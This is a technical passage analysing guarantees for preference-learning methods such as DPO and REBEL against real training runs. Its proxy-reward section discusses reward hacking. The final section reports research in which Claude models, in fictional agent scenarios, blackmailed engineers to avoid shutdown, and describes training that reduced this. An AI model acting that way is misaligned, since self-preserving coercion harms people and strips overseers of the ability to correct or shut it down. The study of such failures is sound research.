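Corruption after the privacy mechanism does more damage than corruption before it, because the correction for the random flips also multiplies the bad labels by c. If corruption comes first, the mechanism flips some of the bad labels, which reduces their effect before the correction.

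The improvement comes from bounding the squared error by a term of order α², where the earlier proof had α. Corrupting a fraction α of labels shifts an average label by order α, and squaring that shift gives α². Apart from their dependence on K, the new rates match known lower bounds, so the remaining error floor is inherent to the problem.

Even with little corruption, K can make the floor large. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2 and C^π† = 10, K is about 47. If the hidden constant is one, 1% corruption without privacy then gives a floor of 0.47 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The earlier bound would give 4.7, which is uninformative because it exceeds the range of the scale.

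Exploration doesn't remove the floor either. When Weng and colleagues apply the same squared loss to XPO, the coverability coefficient replaces the comparison policy's coverage, but α remains. Their proofs for corrupted labels require a bounded loss, and they leave open whether DPO's log loss has a comparable guarantee.

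## Checking a guarantee against a real training run

The floor of 0.47 in the last example came from assumed values of the reward range, V_max and coverage. To check whether a guarantee applies to a particular model, a trainer has to measure these values instead of assuming them. Gao and colleagues report enough about their summarization runs to attempt this. They trained Pythia models with DPO for one epoch on 92,900 preference pairs, with β = 0.05 and 64 pairs per gradient step.

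| Quantity | How to obtain it | Value in a real run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs, n | Count pairs with separate prompts | At most 92,900 |
| Log of the class size | 11.1 for each trainable 16-bit weight | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ for eight billion weights |
| Reward range, R_max | Range of reward-model scores for one prompt | Up to about 14 |
| Implicit reward range, V_max | Largest difference observed (a lower limit) | At least 1.5 |
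| Coverage of the learned policy | Exponential of its KL divergence (a lower limit) | Above 7 × 10¹² |
| Coverage of the optimal policy | No direct method | Unknown |
| Statistical error | Held-out pairs with known rewards or repeated labels | Not reported |
| Optimization gap | Training loss minus the annotators' noise level | Not reported |

The reward range comes from the human-labeled validation data, where rewards run from −6.81 to 7.31. That range pools all prompts, but rewards are comparable only within a prompt, so the true R_max may be much smaller. If two responses to the same prompt differed by the full 14.1, the worse one would win about one comparison in 1.4 million.

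### Measuring the objective directly

Many of the theorems bound a difference in J_β. A trainer with a reward model can estimate J_β as the average score minus β times the KL divergence. The optimal value is unknown, but the reference policy is useful for comparison because its coverage coefficient is 1. The table applies this to the published averages.

| Model and method | Gain in reward score | KL from reference | β · KL | Change in J_β |
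|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 0.61 | 29.6 | 1.48 | −0.87 |
| 1.4B, iterative DPO | 2.24 | 29.7 | 1.49 | +0.75 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 2.78 | 64.3 | 3.22 | −0.44 |
| 2.8B, iterative DPO | 2.75 | 28.1 | 1.41 | +1.34 |

By this estimate, both DPO models finished with a lower objective value than the models they started from. But their win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 24.9% to 42.7% for the smaller model and from 28.2% to 53.7% for the larger one.

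The smaller model's implicit reward averages 1.48 on its own responses and at most zero on the reference policy's responses. The improvement is therefore at least 1.48 when measured by DPO's implicit reward, but 0.61 when measured by the reward model. The gap of at least 0.87 is the reward error on the learned policy's responses. Plain DPO's guarantee controls this error only under all-policy coverage.

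These figures are approximate, partly because the reward model is an estimate of what annotators prefer. Gao and colleagues also list a sampling temperature of 0.1, which concentrates generation on the most likely tokens, so the reported divergences may differ from the policies' divergences at ordinary temperature.

### Class size

An eight-billion-parameter model has a log|Π| of about 8.9 × 10¹⁰, and a dataset like UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000 pairs. The square root of their ratio is about 1,200. With every other constant set to one and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the shortfall is about 1,200 times the largest possible shortfall.

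The usual reply is that the effective dimension of fine-tuning is far smaller than the number of weights. Several facts support this. Training starts from weights that already encode most of what the model needs, and an epoch of 92,900 pairs makes only about 1,450 small updates, so training can reach only a tiny part of the class. Models trained this way also predict held-out preferences better than chance, which the worst-case count gives no reason to expect. Gao and colleagues note that the effective dimension of a kernel replaces the number of weights in the regression error for very wide networks that behave like linear models, but they don't give its value for a language model.

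Training only a low-rank adapter doesn't always reduce the number of trainable parameters. Gao and colleagues used adapters of rank 1,024 for their two smaller models. For a 2,048-by-2,048 weight matrix, an adapter of that rank has as many parameters as the matrix itself.

A validation set avoids the problem because the policy is fixed once training has finished, so the class contains only one policy when it is evaluated on fresh pairs. With 5,000 independent held-out pairs, the measured preference accuracy is within 1.9 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. Choosing among 100 checkpoints widens the margin only to 2.9 points. Class size is therefore irrelevant for judging a finished model, although it still matters for predicting how much data a future run will need. Validation does not solve the coverage problem, because the held-out pairs come from the same distribution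 as the training pairs.

### How far a comparison policy may move

By Jensen's inequality, C^π is at least exp(KL(π ‖ π_ref)), so a divergence of 29.6 nats gives a coefficient above 7 × 10¹², and 64.3 nats gives one above 8 × 10²⁷. An ordinary policy can produce coefficients this large. Over a 53-token summary, 29.6 nats means that each token is on average about 1.7 times as likely as under the reference policy.

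The estimate is also unstable. Song and colleagues measured 44.9 nats for DPO on the same task with a Pythia model of the same size, so the two lower limits on C differ by a factor of four million.

Even with a pessimistic method, which needs coverage only for the comparison policy, that policy can't go far. Take R_max = 2 and 60,000 pairs, and use the tighter of the earlier arguments for inverting the sigmoid. Writing d for log(|Π|/δ), or whatever effective dimension replaces it, ε_stat² is then at most about 94 · d/n. The term √C · ε_stat stays below a chosen limit only if log C, and therefore the divergence, stays below these values:

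| Effective dimension d | Limit of 2 (the full reward range) | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 nats | 0.2 nats |
| 200 | 2.5 nats | none |
| 1,000 | 0.9 nats | none |
| 3,000 | none | none |

These allowances can be compared with best-of-N sampling, in which a policy draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its coefficient is N²/(2N − 1) if no two responses tie. With d = 20, the bound becomes vacuous when the comparison policy picks the best of about 250 samples. A guarantee to within a tenth of the reward range doesn't cover even a policy that picks the better of two samples, which needs 0.29 nats. Covering a policy 29.6 nats away would take at least 3 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

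These calculations treat every response as unrelated to every other. Feature coverage could be much better, but nobody has measured it for the runs discussed here.

A small divergence doesn't indicate a good policy either. Gao and colleagues trained their 2.8B model with four values of REBEL's step size η. The resulting policies had divergences of 10.4, 14.2, 16.9 and 29.0 nats, and win rates of 55.5%, 59.9%, 62.5% and 70.2%, respectively. Win rate rose with divergence, so choosing the policy with the smallest divergence would have meant choosing the one with the lowest win rate.

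### Statistical error

When rewards come from a model, the trainer can easily measure ε_stat by setting aside some response pairs, scoring them, and comparing the score differences with the policy's implicit reward differences.

Gao and colleagues offer something close to this to support their assumption that each round's regression error is small. They plot REBEL's squared loss while training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and describe the error as relatively low for rewards that mostly lie between −10 and 10. But the theorem requires a small error on fresh pairs, and they plot the loss on training pairs, with settings that include four passes over each batch. Also, every log ratio is zero at the start of a round, so the loss equals the mean squared reward gap in the batch. If the policy's responses become more alike, that gap shrinks and the loss falls even if the regression fits the rewards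 no better. A better measure would be the share of the squared gap left after the update, measured on a second batch from the same policy.

With human labels the true rewards are unknown, but two labels per pair are enough to estimate the error in the predicted probabilities. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent judgments of the same pair, each equal to 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The average of

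(p̂ − z₁)(p̂ − z₂)

over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error E[(p̂ − p⋆)²], because the annotators' noise cancels. When choices are close to coin flips, 2,500 such pairs give a standard error of about 0.005. That is just enough to detect a typical error of ten percentage points, whose square is 0.01. The two annotators must be independent draws from the population whose preferences matter, since one person asked twice may repeat a mistake.

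Turning this into ε_stat still requires inverting the sigmoid, which is reasonable for pairs with moderate gaps and unreliable for the extremes.

### Optimization error

Most theorems assume that training finds the exact minimizer. If the training loss of π̂ instead exceeds that of π⋆, the gap adds to the bound on the squared Hellinger distance. The training loss of π⋆ is roughly the annotators' noise level. If that level is 0.58 and training stops at a loss of 0.60, the gap adds 0.02 to the bound, ten times the earlier statistical term of 0.002 for 20,000 pairs.

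Nika and colleagues put a number on the remaining gap for log-linear policies. After t steps of gradient descent on the full dataset, their bound for DPO includes a term of order

(1/β) · (1 − β/n)^t.

With the settings from the summarization run, this term starts at 20 and is still 19.98 after 1,452 steps. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 14 million steps, nearly 10,000 times as many as the run took. The run used small batches and a neural network, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. Even so, it is far too pessimistic for training that raised the win rate by 18 points in one epoch.

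Training for longer to satisfy the theorem's conditions is risky. Each pair has only one label, so the exact minimizer pushes implicit rewards to extremes. In the χPO experiment, DPO's win rate fell with every additional epoch.

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyze the model after a finite period of training rather than at the exact minimizer. They track each pair's implicit reward difference, which they call its reward margin. The gradient on one example changes the margins of all the others in proportion to the similarity of their embeddings (the model's internal representations of the prompts). If examples that call for the same judgment have similar embeddings, training on one moves the margins of the others, and of new examples of that kind, in the right direction. Under their assumptions, all training margins become positive within a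 finite time, and the margins of new examples from the same distribution have the right sign with high probability.

The published version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025), focuses on how the result depends on K, the number of distinct values in the data. The number of examples needed for each value grows as log K. For ten values, the guarantee requires more than 875 examples of each.

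The assumptions are narrow.

- Responses consist of one token. The paper derives the equations for longer responses but proves no guarantee for them.
- The embeddings share a common component, and the different values vary along directions at right angles to one another.
- The loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Margins grow by at most log 3, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 75%.
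- New examples come from the training distribution.

The experiments fit this setting well. For each persona, such as a risk-averse one, models answered yes or no to whether they would make a given statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings for different personas were very similar before the researchers removed the shared component and nearly orthogonal afterwards. Margins grew more slowly as K rose from 1 to 16, whether training changed only the last layer or all the weights. Test error rose almost linearly with K in three models of seven or eight billion parameters (R² between 0.95 and 0.99).

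This supports the account of how diversity slows learning, but ordinary DPO runs go well beyond the theorem's limit of 1.1 on the implicit reward difference. The run by Agarwal and colleagues ended with an average difference of 7.3.

### Bounds as guides to what to change

The people who prove these theorems would expect these numerical results. The best defense of such bounds is that they reduce one problem to another. Gao and colleagues' theorem, for instance, reduces reinforcement learning to regression. If the fit is accurate on fresh pairs and the data cover a good policy, training will find a policy nearly as good. A trainer can then try to improve the fit or the data's coverage, and the bound predicts which changes should help even when its numerical value is useless. Experiments have tested several of these predictions.

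| Prediction | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New responses from the current policy help | Iterative DPO against DPO, summarization | Win rate rose by 4.5 points at 1.4B and 9.4 at 2.8B |
| They also keep the policy closer to the reference | Same runs | True at 2.8B, no difference at 1.4B |
| The size of a reward gap is useful, not just its sign | REBEL's first round against DPO, same chat data | 48.3% against 44.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, nearly equal on Arena-Hard |
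| More rounds reduce the shortfall | Three rounds of REBEL, chat | Arena-Hard fell from 34.5 to 30.0 |
| A χ² penalty limits overoptimization | χPO against DPO | Confirmed for long training, no clear gain at the best settings |
| An exploration bonus helps | XPO against iterative DPO | Gains within the variation between seeds |
| More distinct values slow learning | Im and Li's persona experiments | Confirmed |

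The predictions about where the data come from have held up best. REBEL's theorem covers the best policy of the run and assumes the reward is correct, so the failure of additional rounds doesn't contradict it. Gao and colleagues suspect that overfitting to the training set caused the failure.

These predictions have held up fairly well, but they weren't very demanding. Most only give the direction of an effect, and practitioners could have guessed some of them without a theorem. A smaller upper bound also doesn't imply a smaller error. For example, ratings improved the bound exponentially but brought only a modest benefit. The theory deserves more credit for predicting specific failures, such as a policy that fits its pairs well but puts its probability on responses the pairs don't cover.

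### Annotators' reward and proxy rewards

If every term in a bound were small, the trained policy would score nearly as well as the comparison policy on r⋆, the reward that explains the annotators' choices, averaged over prompts like those in training. If annotators favor confident answers over accurate ones, r⋆ scores confident answers higher than accurate ones, and more data only bring the policy closer to maximizing r⋆. If a reward model supplies the labels, r⋆ is that model's score.

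A higher reward-model score does not always mean a higher win rate with another judge. Among the 2.8B summarization models, DPO's average reward-model score was slightly higher than PPO's (2.40 versus 2.37), but PPO's win rate was almost 14 points higher with GPT-4 as the judge.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound for this situation. They assume that a proxy reward has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward on responses from a base policy, which here is π_ref. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, their theorem becomes

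true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · (C^π − 1)) ],

where gains are relative to the base policy and each σ is a standard deviation over its responses. C^π − 1 is the χ² divergence in their convention, twice the version used for χPO.

Suppose the policy again uses best-of-N sampling, keeping the response with the highest proxy score, with r = 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores. All gains in the table are in standard deviations.

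| Samples N | KL in nats | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.34 | −0.10 | 2.11 |

By 64 samples, the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement, although the true reward keeps rising in the well-behaved case. The two differ because a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary responses still allows the proxy to badly overrate a few rare ones, which stronger selection is more likely to pick. For a DPO model 29.6 nats from its reference, the penalty inside the brackets exceeds a million standard deviations.

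Laidlaw and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true reward can be increased. But if the right-hand side is positive for a trained policy, the true reward has improved. A trainer who knows r can check whether the right-hand side is positive. Estimating r requires measuring the true reward on some base-policy responses, which is feasible when the true reward is an expert's quality rating and much harder when it is a long-term effect on users.

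In their language-model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Reinforcement learning without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With each penalty at its best setting, the true reward instead rose to 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL (medians over five seeds). The medians hardly differ, but the results were more consistent with χ², which had a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.27 for KL. The "true" reward is also imperfect. The researchers didn't train on it because they found that it, too, could be hacked with enough optimization.

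### Preference accuracy and response quality

Training software often reports accuracy, the share of pairs for which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Wills and colleagues prove that this accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss) below the best possible value, so an excess loss of 0.005 means a gap of at most ten percentage points. They also caution that high accuracy doesn't establish that the model generates better responses.

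Implicit rewards compare the policy with the reference, so a pair can count as correct even when the policy still favors the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy gives a preferred response a probability of 0.01 and a rejected one 0.20, and training changes these to 0.005 and 0.05. The ratio has moved from 1:20 to 1:10 in favor of the preferred response, so the pair counts as correct. But the preferred response is now half as likely as before and still only a tenth as likely as the rejected one. The total probability of all other responses, about which this pair gives no information, has risen from 79% to 94.5%.

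*Ranking accuracy*, a stricter measure, is how often the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability outright. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) calculates what this accuracy would be if training optimized the objective perfectly on true preferences. This ideal is sometimes below 100%, because the optimal policy keeps part of the reference policy's ranking. Many leading models of the time fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of it. DPO rarely corrected pairs of responses that the reference policy had ranked wrongly.

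Im and Li's analysis offers an explanation. If margins grow by at most log 3, DPO can't reverse a pair when the reference policy favors the rejected response by a factor of more than 3^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 59,000, but two 200-token responses reach it if their average token probabilities differ by just 5.6%.

### New situations

The guarantees bound the error averaged over prompts from the training distribution. They extend to unseen prompts of the same kinds, but a change in the mix of prompts requires another change of measure. If one kind makes up 0.1% of the training prompts and all of the prompts in some later use, the root-mean-square reward error can be about 32 (√1,000) times as large. For a kind that never appeared in training, the bound is infinite.

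Anthropic ran into a practical version of this problem with its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. The models behaved badly in some fictional scenarios where they acted as agents, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this behavior mainly to gaps in the safety training.

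Researchers first tried training on scenarios similar to the tests. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of these scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to act unethically. Misaligned behavior in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training directly on cases like the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

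A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step where Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19%.

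These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs and no estimate of coverage, so they don't test DPO theory. They are still relevant to what a coverage coefficient would have to capture for new situations. The test-like scenarios cover the tests far better than the advice conversations do when coverage is measured by the probability of the prompts, yet the model learned more per token from the advice conversations. Feature coverage could in principle explain this if both kinds of prompt depend on the same internal features, but Kutasov and colleagues did not examine the models' features.
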